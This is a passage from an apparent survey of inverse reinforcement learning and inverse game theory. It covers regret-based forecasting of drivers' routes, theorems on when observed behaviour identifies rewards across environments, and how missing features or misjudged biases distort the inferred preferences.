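Regret′(σ′ | w) ≤ κ · Regret(σ | w) for every w.

Waugh and colleagues assume, without proof, that if players did well by some set of weights in the old game, they will also do fairly well by those weights in the new one. They say that this may not hold.

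Transfer rationality fails whenever a new feature starts to matter. Suppose none of the old roads is scenic. A driver who cared only about seeing scenery, or only about avoiding it, would have had no regret. If the city builds a scenic road, transfer rationality requires zero regret in the new game under both sets of weights, so everyone would have to both take the scenic road and avoid it. Changing κ doesn't help, because it multiplies the old regret, which is zero.

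The method therefore allows each constraint to miss by an amount ν, called slack, and subtracts Cν from the entropy it maximises. The constant C sets how costly slack is. With κ absorbed into the units of regret, the forecast σ̂′ satisfies

Regret′(σ̂′ | w) ≤ Regret(σ | w) + ν‖w‖₁,

apart from the sampling error in estimating σ. With one driver, one old road and one scenic road, ν has to be at least half the difference in scenery. Without evidence about a taste for scenery, the method can do no better than hedge.

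This inequality holds because the method imposes it on the forecast, so it is not evidence for transfer rationality, which is an assumption about the players themselves. The method carries over the observed feature changes and solves a new optimisation problem for each new game, rather than inferring one set of weights in the old game and planning with it in the new one.

The extended version adds a less demanding approach for games drawn at random from one source, such as the same road network in varying weather. The players' weights stay the same in every game, and the constraints apply to average regret across games. If the actions also mean the same thing in every game, one set of fitted parameters gives forecasts for games not yet observed. Like the bounds for random draws in maximum margin planning, the approach doesn't cover a change that no earlier game contained, such as a new highway.

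### Seven drivers and four changed games

Waugh and colleagues tested transfer on a simulated routing game in which seven drivers each choose one of four routes home at rush hour. The features are travel time, distance, fuel and time standing still. The drivers mainly want a short trip and care slightly about fuel. Their joint behaviour is close to the correlated equilibrium with the highest total utility.

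In the original game, the method came close to its best performance after 16 observations. It predicted better than both logistic regression on the outcomes' utility features and maximum entropy inverse optimal control fitted to each driver separately. A simple count of how often each joint action occurs overtook it only after about 10,000 observations. The sample bound does not explain this success, because with 16 observations it allows an error larger than any possible regret. According to the extended version, the method's rationality assumption is false here, since the drivers also coordinate to raise their total utility.

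They then changed the game in four ways and compared log losses, where lower is better:

| Change | Logistic regression | Waugh and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| An eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| A gas shortage | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Construction on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

The regret-based method predicted better in all four games, and by the widest margin when the drivers had a new option. One game changed the options, another the number of players and a third the travel times. Waugh and colleagues simulated the fourth, a gas shortage, by making fuel more important to the drivers, so it does not test a fixed mapping from features to utility.

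We can compare these losses only with one another. Waugh and colleagues report a loss of about 6.8 for a forecast that treats all joint actions as equally likely. With 16,384 joint actions, that loss should be 14 in bits or 9.7 in natural logarithms, and higher with an extra route or driver. It is therefore unclear how much of the possible improvement the method achieved.

The results compare two ways of using utility features, and they favour the one that accounts for what each driver could gain by switching. Waugh and colleagues take them as evidence for learning utility weights instead of copying behaviour. But the logistic regression also puts weights on utility features and carries them to the new game, because a method that copies joint actions can't make a forecast there at all. Waugh and colleagues did not report transfer results for inverse optimal control fitted to each driver,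 which would have been the closest comparison with the single-agent method.

### Students and hotel chains

The extended version adds two data sets of real decisions. In the first, from a prediction competition, groups of four students decided at the same time whether to enter a market in each of 50 rounds. Entrants earned 10 − kE on average, where E was the number of entrants and k was a number the students didn't know. Those who stayed out earned zero on average. The full data set has 30,000 observations, and Waugh and colleagues used the last 25 rounds of each game.

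Assigning equal probability to all 16 joint decisions gives a loss of 4 bits, and counting past joint decisions did only slightly better. With expected utility as the only feature, the regret-based method beat logistic regression at every sample size. When both methods also used summaries of earlier rounds, the gap narrowed, and logistic regression did better on small samples. Recent play seems to contain much of the information that the regret features provide.

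The second data set covers six mid-scale hotel chains in 40 Texas counties over 15 years, with 2,205 observations. Each quarter, a chain could open a hotel, close one or do nothing, so there were 729 possible joint actions. No chain acted more than 80 per cent of the time, so counting past joint actions already gives a low loss of 1.58. Logistic regression reduced this loss by 2.6 per cent, inverse optimal control by 4.3 per cent, and the regret-based method, with the added constraint on expected features, by 6.3 per cent. The three methods were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, so the difference in their losses came from predicting which one would.

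The features included each county's zoning restrictions, taxes and building costs. Without these regulatory features, the logistic regression was slightly but significantly worse at predicting whether any chain would act. Waugh and colleagues tested all the models by cross-validation on the 40 counties but did not forecast what the chains would do if a county changed its rules. The simulated routing game is therefore the only test of transfer in either version of the paper.

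## Proofs on what behaviour in one or several environments reveals

Waugh and colleagues had to assume that low regret carries over from an old game to a new one. For a single agent, theorists have worked out which forecasts need such an assumption. They usually assume the observer has unlimited data, and so knows the dynamics and exactly how often the agent takes each action in each state. Even then, a reward of zero everywhere may still fit an optimal agent's behaviour. Excluding that reward is not enough to identify the agent's reward, because two kinds of change to a reward leave behaviour the same, and both matter for transfer.

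### Moving reward through time

Suppose the reward r(s, a, s′) depends on the state, the action and the next state. Potential shaping assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to every state and replaces the reward with

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Shaping adds γΦ(s′) when the agent arrives in s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) one step later, which is the same amount after discounting. Along any path, these terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no policy can change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999) that shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics.

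For example, a household might decide each year whether to own a car, with γ = 0.9 and Φ equal to 10 if it owns one and 0 if it doesn't. Shaping then adds 9 for buying the car, subtracts 1 for each year of keeping it and subtracts 10 for giving it up. If the household buys a car and gives it up a year later, the discounted changes add up to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If it keeps the car forever, they add up to 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …), also 0. A household that likes buying cars and dislikes giving them up can therefore behave exactly like one with neither feeling.

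The cancellation depends on the discount factor. If the household becomes less patient and γ falls to 0.8, the same changes make owning a car for a year 9 − 8 = 1 unit more attractive, so two rewards that gave identical forecasts can now give different ones.

### Road or mud

The other change moves reward between the possible results of one action. Suppose an action leads to road or mud with equal chance, and another action gives a certain reward of 0.5. The agent refuses the first action whether road is worth 1 and mud −1 or both are worth 0, because its expected reward is 0 in both cases. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call any change that preserves the expected reward of every action a redistribution over next states.

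The table shows the average value of the action as the chance of road changes, under three rewards that we could not tell apart from any amount of behaviour at even odds. The agent should accept whenever the value exceeds 0.5.

| Chance of road | Road 0, mud 0 | Road 1, mud −1 | Road 30, mud −30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (refuse) | 0 (refuse) | 0 (refuse) |
| 51% | 0 (refuse) | 0.02 (refuse) | 0.60 (accept) |
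| 90% | 0 (refuse) | 0.80 (accept) | 24 (accept) |

At 90 per cent, the first two rewards give different forecasts. The last column shows that even a tiny change in the odds can make the forecasts differ if the rewards can be large enough.

Redistribution also allows any reward for a transition that never happens, such as crossing a bridge that does not exist yet. Only features the bridge shares with existing roads can narrow that reward down.

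### The theorem against guaranteed transfer

Skalse and Abate (2024) generalise examples like this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an observer watches an agent under one set of dynamics and wants the best policy under another. If the dynamics differ in even one state, some pair of rewards fits the same behaviour under the first set but has different optimal policies under the second. The theorem covers optimal agents and the two standard models of noisy agents, because redistribution leaves the behaviour of all three unchanged.

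In a second theorem, Skalse and Abate measure how severe this problem can be, using a distance between two rewards that is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For any observed behaviour and any change in dynamics, however small, the rewards that fit the behaviour include pairs whose distance under the new dynamics is arbitrarily close to 1.

Their example is a slippery grid, where trying to move right takes the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these results. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal slide, which also averages 1. If the rewards for moving left are the opposite values, both functions give each action the same average reward on the slippery grid. Without slipping, moving right is better under the first function and moving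 left is better under the second.

Skalse and Abate use potential shaping to prove matching results for a changed discount factor. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect the next state, because the agent there never has to choose between a reward now and a reward later.

These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible reward, but they don't imply that a typical forecast will fail. They also assume that the observer sees only one source environment, that rewards can be any size, and that no features tie one transition's reward to another's. The ambiguity doesn't matter within the source environment, because Skalse and Abate show that a noisy agent's behaviour there determines how its reward ranks all policies, including those it seldom follows.

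### What a second environment adds

The replies to the theorem mostly concern noisy agents. If an agent takes better actions more often, according to a known formula, then how often it takes each of its worse actions is also evidence about its reward. The taxi driver who always charged at station C never showed whether A was better than B. Suppose the driver instead goes to C 70 per cent of the time, to A 20 per cent and to B 10 per cent, and follows the soft version of Bellman's equation from the maximum entropy method. Then γ times the difference in reward between A and B equals ln 2. With γ = 0.9, the reward for A is 0.77 higher than for B, and if C closes the driver will choose A two times in three.

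This works in one environment because each station's reward depends only on the station. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give conditions under which it works for such rewards in general, and then ask about rewards r(s, a) that depend on the action as well. For a noisy agent, with reward measured in units of the noise,

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s),

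where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. Rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The observer knows π and p but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that every choice of V gives a reward that fits the behaviour, and that no other rewards fit. Counting unknowns makes this plausible. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries, but the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one value of V for each state.

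The last two terms look like potential shaping, but they contain the dynamics p, so a reward that is equivalent to the true one in the source environment stops being equivalent when p changes. In the car example, suppose stricter inspections scrap one car in ten each year. Shaping subtracts 1 when the household keeps its car and 10 when it loses the car, so the average change for trying to keep it is now −1.9, while an observer who recorded a single reward for "keep the car" would still use −1.

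The same dependence on p makes a second environment informative. If an agent with the same reward acts under dynamics p₁ and p₂, the two versions of the formula must give the same r(s, a) for every state and action. That makes nk equations for 2n unknown values. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to all rewards changes no choice. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if, in effect, this is the only freedom left. The behaviour then either determines the reward up to a constant or is inconsistent with any single reward for both environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with a different potential in each environment can produce the same wrong reward in both.

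The road-and-mud example needs only two equations. Let an agent choose noisily, so that the log odds of accepting equal the average value of the action minus 0.5. If road is worth 1 and mud −1, the agent accepts 38 per cent of the time at even odds and 57 per cent of the time when road is 90 per cent likely. The log odds are −0.5 and 0.3, so

0.5r + 0.5m = 0 and 0.9r + 0.1m = 0.8,

where r and m are the rewards for road and mud. The only solution is r = 1 and m = −1, and it implies an acceptance rate for any other odds.

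A third environment can test the assumption that the reward is fixed. If road is 70 per cent likely, this agent should accept about 48 per cent of the time. If it accepts 70 per cent of the time, no fixed r and m fit all three rates, so the observer knows that the agent's tastes, or the assumed link from utility to choice, changed with the odds. Behaviour in one environment could not have revealed this, because for any behaviour that gives every action a positive probability, there is some r(s, a) that fits it.

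Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check as they state it. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent test on the rank of a matrix, the number of its columns that carry independent information. For each action a, write the block

[ I − γ₁P₁ₐ , I − γ₂P₂ₐ ]

and stack the blocks for all the actions. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the stack has rank 2n − 1. In 100 trials with randomly generated dynamics for 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. Environments that differ at random therefore seem to pass easily. Real ones may have structure that makes them fail.

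### How different the environments must be

The rank test assumes perfect knowledge of behaviour, so with finite data the reward estimates can be very imprecise even when the test is passed. Suppose the second environment in the road-and-mud example offers road with a chance of 51 per cent instead of 90. The two equations still have a single solution. But with 1,000 observed choices at each of the two odds, the estimated reward for road, whose true value is 1, has a standard error of about 4.6, compared with 0.08 when the second chance is 90 per cent.

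Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct an extreme case with two states, where the true reward favours state 1. In the first environment, the agent's actions don't affect which state it reaches. In the second, one action in one state has a slight effect. The pair of environments passes the rank test however slight that effect is. But the opposite of the true reward fits the behaviour in the first environment perfectly and in the second almost perfectly, because an agent that can hardly influence anything behaves much the same whatever its reward. An agent given the reversed reward in an environment where actions determine the state will head for the wrong state.

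Their remedy is to measure the angle between the sets of reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged in each environment. In the road-and-mud example, each set is a line in the plane of r and m. At even odds, the line contains all changes that add as much to r as they take from m. At 90 per cent, it contains those that take nine times as much from m as they add to r. The angle between these lines is about 39 degrees, so they are close together only near the point where they cross. For chances of 50 and 51 per cent, the angle is about 1.1 degrees, and the lines stay close together for a long way.

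With more states, the sets have more dimensions and there are several angles between them, called principal angles. The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to all rewards never changes behaviour. The second smallest, θ₂, shows how nearly the environments share another blind spot. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the learned reward makes the observed behaviour optimal to within ε̂ in both environments, then the policy it recommends under any other dynamics loses at most

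ε̂ / [ ησ sin²(θ₂/2) ].

Here η and σ are constants that depend on the form of the noise and the size of the problem. When θ₂ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound.

The constants can make the guarantee useless in practice. For the usual model of noise, the bound contains the factor |A|^(2+H) · exp(2RH/τ), where |A| is the number of actions, H is 1/(1 − γ), R is the largest reward and τ is the amount of noise. With two actions, γ = 0.9, and R and τ both 1, this factor alone is about 2 trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and note that the theorem covers the worst case. The guarantee also weakens as τ falls, because an agent that seldom errs gives little evidence about the options it rejects.

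They also prove that a single environment is enough for small changes. If the learned reward fits the source perfectly, the loss in the target is at most

2D² sin²(θ_max) / η,

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between source and target, and D is the largest distance between any two rewards that the observer considers possible. As the target approaches the source, θ_max goes to zero and so does the loss.

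This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that an arbitrarily small change in dynamics can reverse the ranking of policies, because the two results differ in D. Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size and ignore scale when they compare them, so a pair like 30 and −30 can outweigh all other rewards once the odds move by one percentage point. If no reward can exceed 1 in size, the agent in the table refuses at 51 per cent under every reward that averages zero at even odds. A planner who can defend a limit on how strongly people feel about road and mud may therefore be able to forecast the effects of a small change from behaviour in one environment, but the limit helps much less with a large change.

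### Forecasts that do not need the whole reward

An observer who wants a forecast does not need to identify the true reward if every reward that fits the data gives the same forecast. Skalse and colleagues compare the ambiguity that the data leave about the reward with the ambiguity that is acceptable for the intended use.

Many problems include a variable that evolves independently of the agent's actions, such as the weather or the stock market. Rolland and colleagues prove that in such problems, no number of environments identifies the reward up to a constant. An agent may enjoy sunny days, but since it cannot bring them about, we cannot infer from its actions how much. Not knowing this has no effect on any forecast as long as the weather stays beyond the agent's control, but it would matter if the agent could move to a sunnier town.

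They therefore set a weaker requirement, that every reward fitting two source environments gives the optimal policy in a third. Another rank test determines whether this holds. The two sources suffice if watching the agent in the third environment as well would reveal nothing more about its reward. This condition is also necessary, because if it fails, some reward that fits both sources gives a worse policy in the third environment.

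One of their examples is a standard 400-state model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Observing the firm under two levels of volatility, 0.02 and 0.04, gives a matrix of rank 552, far short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. The test for forecasts still succeeds for a volatility of 0.6, fifteen times the higher observed level. So the size of a change is a poor guide to whether behaviour after it can be predicted. That depends on whether some part of the reward that had no effect on behaviour before the change affects it afterwards.

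Features reduce the ambiguity further, provided they are the right ones. In the same model, the firm's reward is a weighted sum of its sales, remaining capital and investment. An observer who knows this has to find 3 weights instead of 8,000 separate rewards, and Rolland and colleagues find that behaviour in the two source environments then identifies the reward exactly. Features can also make a second environment unnecessary. If a single map has one valley where the chance of road is 50 per cent and another where it is 90 per cent, and the agent values road and mud the same in both, that map supplies the two equations we needed earlier.

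Economists reached a similar conclusion using models of dynamic choice. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that choices do not determine payoffs even if the economist knows the discount factor and the distribution of the random influences on choice. The economist must also assume the payoff of one option in every state. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, studied which counterfactuals, meaning forecasts of what people would choose under an untried policy, are the same for all payoffs consistent with the observed choices.

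The formula for r(s, a) implies that the economist can forecast the effects of some policies without knowing which reward is true. Suppose two rewards fit the same choices, and a new tax subtracts the same known amount from the payoff of buying a car under both. Neither the difference between the rewards nor the dynamics change, so both rewards still predict the same behaviour. The same argument applies if a policy removes an option.

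It fails if a policy raises one option's payoff by 10 per cent, because 10 per cent of an unknown payoff is a different amount under each reward. It also generally fails if the policy changes the dynamics, as the stricter car inspections did. In these cases the forecast depends on what the economist assumed about the option whose payoffs the data could not reveal. Setting those payoffs to zero is therefore a harmless convention for the tax, but not for these policies.

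Even for the tax, the economist must know the change in units of utility. Converting a tax of 5,000 euros into utility requires inferring the weight of a euro from past choices, which is possible only if prices have varied for some other reason.

### Choosing where to watch

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes ambiguity that no experiment could remove, such as the scale of the reward, from ambiguity that remains only because the observer has watched too little. It shows that an experimenter who can set any dynamics can remove the second kind with a small number of environments.

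The road-and-mud example suggests why so few are enough. Suppose an agent that never errs values road at 1, mud at 0, and grass somewhere in between. The observer knows the values of road and mud but not of grass. The observer offers the agent a choice between grass for certain and an even chance of road or mud. If the agent takes the grass, its value is at least 0.5, and the next offer can raise the chance of road to 75 per cent. Each choice halves the remaining range, so seven choices locate the value of grass to within 0.01.

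Experimenters can seldom choose an environment's transition probabilities freely. Amin and Singh show that when experimenters have a fixed list of environments and can use only some of them, a greedy rule does approximately as well as the best selection. The rule always picks the environment that reveals the most, given what is already known.

Villin and colleagues extend this idea to noisy agents and finite data. Their learner has a list of available dynamics and can request expert demonstrations under any of them. It first cycles through the whole list until its estimate of the reward is reliable. It then requests demonstrations under the dynamics where the expert's behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

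They prove that the worst loss across the list then falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total number of demonstrations. The length of the list affects only the opening phase. If the learner kept cycling through the list, their analysis would give a bound proportional to the list's length, since one informative environment among a hundred would get one demonstration in a hundred. The improvement depends on the reward being a weighted sum of known features and on the learner knowing how noisy the expert is.

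For dynamics outside the list, the bound has an extra term that no number of demonstrations can reduce. It measures how far behaviour in the target depends on parts of the reward that do not affect behaviour anywhere on the list. For example, laps on a dry test track will not show how much a driver fears ice. Better selection from the list cannot reduce this term either, so the experimenter has to add an environment where those parts of the reward affect behaviour, such as an icy road.

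### Errors that travel from source to target

If the ambiguity is settled, only sampling error remains. The obvious procedure is to estimate the reward from the source data and then plan with it in the target as if it were exact. Hao and colleagues analysed this procedure in May 2026 and found that, to a first approximation, doubling the error that remains in the source equations doubles its contribution to the error in the target.

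One proposal is to solve the Bellman equations for the source and target environments together. The observer then fits the source equations according to what the target calculation needs, and small errors in the source equations cancel to first order. The remaining effect is proportional to the square of the error, so halving an error cuts its effect to a quarter. With unlimited data, solving the equations together or separately would give the same answer, and errors in the estimated dynamics of the two environments still affect both methods.

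A drawback of the joint method is that its guarantee requires source data covering the states and actions that matter in the target, whereas the two-step method can estimate the reward before anyone has chosen a target. Hao and colleagues also assume that the observer has already picked one reward from all those that fit the observed behaviour, by fixing the average reward of some reference policy in every state. Their bounds limit the distance between the estimated forecast and the forecast that this choice implies. If the choice is wrong, even an exact estimate of the chosen reward can give the wrong forecast, for the same reason that economists' forecasts can be wrong when they set an option's payoffs to zero.

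### One unseen problem or a sequence with feedback

Skalse and Abate prove that no observer can guarantee transfer to new dynamics. This is consistent with an earlier result by Gupta and colleagues, who answer a different question. They prove that a learner's total loss stays below a fixed limit even if an adversary changes the options in every round.

A learner that has watched the agent at even odds may believe that road and mud are both worth 0, when they are really worth 1 and −1. On the first day that road is 90 per cent likely, the learner predicts refusal, and following that advice would lower the agent's expected reward by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Skalse and Abate's theorem is about this first day, when nothing in the earlier data could have prevented the mistake. The learner then sees the agent accept, which rules out its old estimate. The low-regret theorem is about all the days together.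 It allows a mistake that loses reward whenever a new part of the reward first affects the decision, but it limits the total loss from such mistakes.

The low-regret theorems also make assumptions that the impossibility theorem does not. They limit the length of the weight vector, which excludes rewards like 30 and −30 on the same scale. They describe every option by the same features, so what the learner finds out about mud one day still applies the next.

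*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Amin, Jiang and Singh, connects the two kinds of result. It proves upper and lower limits on how many times a machine that acts for a person can surprise that person with a bad choice, even if an adversary picks the tasks. Gupta and colleagues' bound also gives a limit of this kind if we treat each policy's expected feature totals as an option and update the weights only after a surprise. With 25 features the total loss stays below 65, so there can be fewer than 650 surprises that each lose more than 0.1. The machine may never learn the person's full reward, since it only has to stop making high-loss mistakes about the parts that come up.

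This also explains a disagreement about *Maximum Margin Planning*. Cao and colleagues note that it uses several environments but explicitly does not try to estimate the true reward, and *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists it among methods that do not aim to generalise to new tasks. Ratliff and colleagues intended their weights for new maps, but their guarantees rest on feedback or on maps drawn from one source, not on a true reward. The identification theorems need no feedback in the target environment, but they assume that a true reward exists and that the model of how the agent errs is correct.

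The planner who must make a single forecast about an unbuilt bridge cannot wait for feedback, so they have to ask whether drivers' past choices already depended on everything that will matter on the bridge. This may be the case if tolls and travel times have varied enough on existing roads. But if the bridge will be the first road in the region exposed to high winds, the planner also needs evidence from a place where roads are exposed to such winds.

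## What goes wrong when the agent or the features are modelled wrongly

The theorems on identification assume that the observer has listed the right features and knows how the agent turns utility into choices. If either assumption is wrong, the model is misspecified, and it can fit the old choices perfectly but still predict the new ones wrongly. The same can happen when the features and the model of the agent are right but the weights change from one situation to another.

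### A missing feature

A driver values a minute saved at 0.30 euros and a comfortable road at 3 euros. A comfortable toll road that saves 10 minutes is therefore worth 6 euros to the driver, who pays the 5-euro toll. An observer who records only minutes and euros infers that the driver values a minute at 0.50 euros or more. A second toll road then opens that also saves 10 minutes but is uncomfortable. By the observer's estimate, this road is worth at least 5 euros to the driver, so the observer predicts that the driver will pay its toll of 4.50 euros. But the road is worth only 3 euros to the driver, who refuses because paying would mean a loss of 1.50 euros.

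The inferred value of a minute includes the value of comfort. It gives the right forecast as long as every fast road is also comfortable, and more data of the same kind would only make the observer more confident in it. If all the old toll roads were comfortable and saved 10 minutes, the observer would see the driver accept every toll up to 6 euros and conclude that a minute is worth 0.60 euros.

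Data in which the time saved varies can expose the error. A comfortable road is worth 4.50 euros to this driver if it saves 5 minutes and 9 euros if it saves 20. So the driver pays 4 euros for the first, which implies that a minute is worth at least 0.80 euros, and refuses to pay 10 euros for the second, which implies that a minute is worth at most 0.50 euros. No single value of a minute fits both choices, so the observer knows that the model is wrong. But the missing feature could be comfort, safety, scenery or anything else that the toll roads have in common.

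Sometimes the agent saw something that nobody recorded. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give healthcare as an example. A doctor's decision may be close to optimal given what the doctor could see, but look like a mistake to an analyst who has only the patient's chart. The rewards the analyst infers may then be misleading. Their method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the agent's actions look optimal. A large change suggests the records lack something important.

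A missing feature does more damage when a machine uses the inferred weights to choose on someone's behalf. At 0.50 a minute, a navigation service values an uncomfortable road that saves 15 minutes at 7.50 and a comfortable one that saves 10 minutes at 5 euros, so it recommends the first. To the driver they are worth 4.50 and 6 euros. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses the same effect in AI systems trained on people's preferences. It writes the learned reward as

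r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is what people really find acceptable and s is a feature that earned reward in the training data but has no intrinsic connection to acceptability when the system is in use. Optimising r pushes the system towards outputs where r is high, and some of these are high only because of s.

### A wrong model of the agent

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans collected cases in which the features may be right but the observer misunderstands the agent. For example, a person walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew the opening hours infers that the person likes walking, and would predict another walk tomorrow. But if the person didn't know the café was closed, they wanted coffee and will go somewhere else.

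In a longer example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. Each day she can do the work, which lowers her utility by 1, or put it off. The reward for finishing falls very slightly with each day of delay, so a rational agent would do the task on the first day or never. Alice does it on the last. Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to her choices. The first assumed that she chooses optimally apart from random errors. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the work. When she finished on the last day, its estimate returned roughly to where it had started, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as noise. The second model allowed for Alice giving too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task. If somebody had moved the deadline to the seventh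 day, the first model would have predicted that she would miss it.

A false belief does less harm to predictions if the agent also holds it in the new problem. Suppose a navigation app doubles every time saving it reports, and a driver who sees "20 minutes" pays 4 euros for a real saving of 10. The driver's choice implies a value of at least 0.20 euros a minute, but an observer who uses the real saving infers at least 0.40. If the app also doubles the saving on a new bridge, the two errors cancel, and the observer's forecast is as good as one based on the driver's beliefs. But if a sign at the bridge shows the correct saving, the observer will overestimate how many drivers use it.

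### Can behaviour separate preferences from biases?

An obvious response is to infer the agent's biases along with the weights. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone does not make this possible. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. All the observer sees is the resulting policy, p(R). The driver who pays 4 euros to save 10 minutes might be any of the following:

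- someone who likes saving time, dislikes paying, and picks the best option;
- someone who dislikes saving time, likes paying, and always picks the worst option by their own lights;
- someone who wants nothing and acts out of habit.

Any reward R fits any policy, because we can define a planner that ignores R and always produces that policy. Watching the person in more environments need not help, because we can define the planner to produce what they do there too. A machine that acts for the person also can't use caution to limit its regret, which is the value it loses compared with the best policy for a given reward. Whatever it does, there is some possible reward for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

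Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Any such program also determines the behaviour, so a few more lines can turn it into a description of a planner that just reproduces that behaviour and a reward of zero. This empty explanation is therefore never much longer than the shortest one. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds only a few symbols, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a reward from its opposite.

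They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the empty one, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. They do not prove this step. The reasonable explanation could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate something as complicated as human behaviour. Even then, its reversal would be only slightly longer.

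This ambiguity does not always affect forecasts. The first two drivers in the list behave identically at every new bridge, because the second driver's reversed taste and reversed planner cancel out. An observer who carries over both the reward and the planner will therefore make the same forecast under either explanation. The third driver is a problem for forecasting, since a habit formed on one road doesn't determine what the driver will do on another. The greatest danger is combining the reward from one explanation with the planner from another. A robot that competently maximised the second driver's reward, for example, would seek out slow, expensive roads. Engineers separate the reward from its planner in this way when they learn a reward from a person and give it to a robot that plans better.

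Steinhardt and Evans give the related example of Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in many changed circumstances, but it may still be false, because he may be addicted. If he is, a machine that offered him cigarettes would not be helping him.

### Adding assumptions, or learning the bias

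Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", such as a view of what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to find out how few assumptions would be enough. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar problems. The reversed explanation also satisfies this assumption, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

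The experiments used simulated agents in random mazes of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares in each maze carried rewards or penalties. The twelve kinds of agent included short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, and half of the kinds also made random errors. A neural network learned how each kind of agent plans, and the learner used this network to infer the rewards. The score is the reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

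| What the learner assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0 |
| The agent takes better actions more often | 79.7 |
| Nothing about the agent's planner | 2.6 |
| The agent's planner is close to optimal | 86.4 |
| The rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks are known | 89.5 |

Learning the bias was better than assuming a wrong one, but only with an extra assumption. When the agent was optimal, replacing the exact planner with a learned neural network lowered the score from 98.1 to between 87 and 89. But the learner with the exact planner scored only 8.7 when the agent made random errors.

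Shah and colleagues also moved the mazes' walls, kept the rewards the same, and used each learner's inferred planner and rewards to predict the agents' actions. For the six kinds of agent that made no random errors, the learner that assumed nothing about the planner predicted 63 to 73 per cent of actions, compared with 56 to 64 per cent for the learner that assumed a nearly optimal planner. Yet the rewards inferred by the first learner were almost useless to a perfect planner, so good forecasts in a new problem are weak evidence that the inferred reward is right.

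*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that a bias can help an observer who models it correctly. In one driving example, a driver who plans well merges in the same way whether or not they care much about speed, while a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they do, so the short-sighted driver's behaviour reveals more about their preferences. In simulations on 20 random decision problems, seven of eight types of bias had some strength at which behaviour was more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. But treating a biased person as rational apart from random errors could be worse than keeping the initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better.

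There may be no reward function that reproduces a biased agent's behaviour, even in the problem where the observer watched it. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends not to notice ice, then fitted a conventional model that assumed the driver sees everything. The model could include a bonus for crossing ice, and its discount factor and amount of random error could also be adjusted. The best fit was noisier than the driver's behaviour and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also mostly avoided one of two icy patches that the driver had crossed about equally often.

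The difference matters for forecasts, because a warning sign would change the route of a driver who overlooks ice but not that of a driver who enjoys it. Banerjee and colleagues recovered the attention biases of 215 simulated drivers from 12 minutes of driving each, in scenes taken from real traffic. However, they gave their method the true rewards, and either the bias or the reward is much easier to infer when the other is known.

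### Which errors a model tolerates

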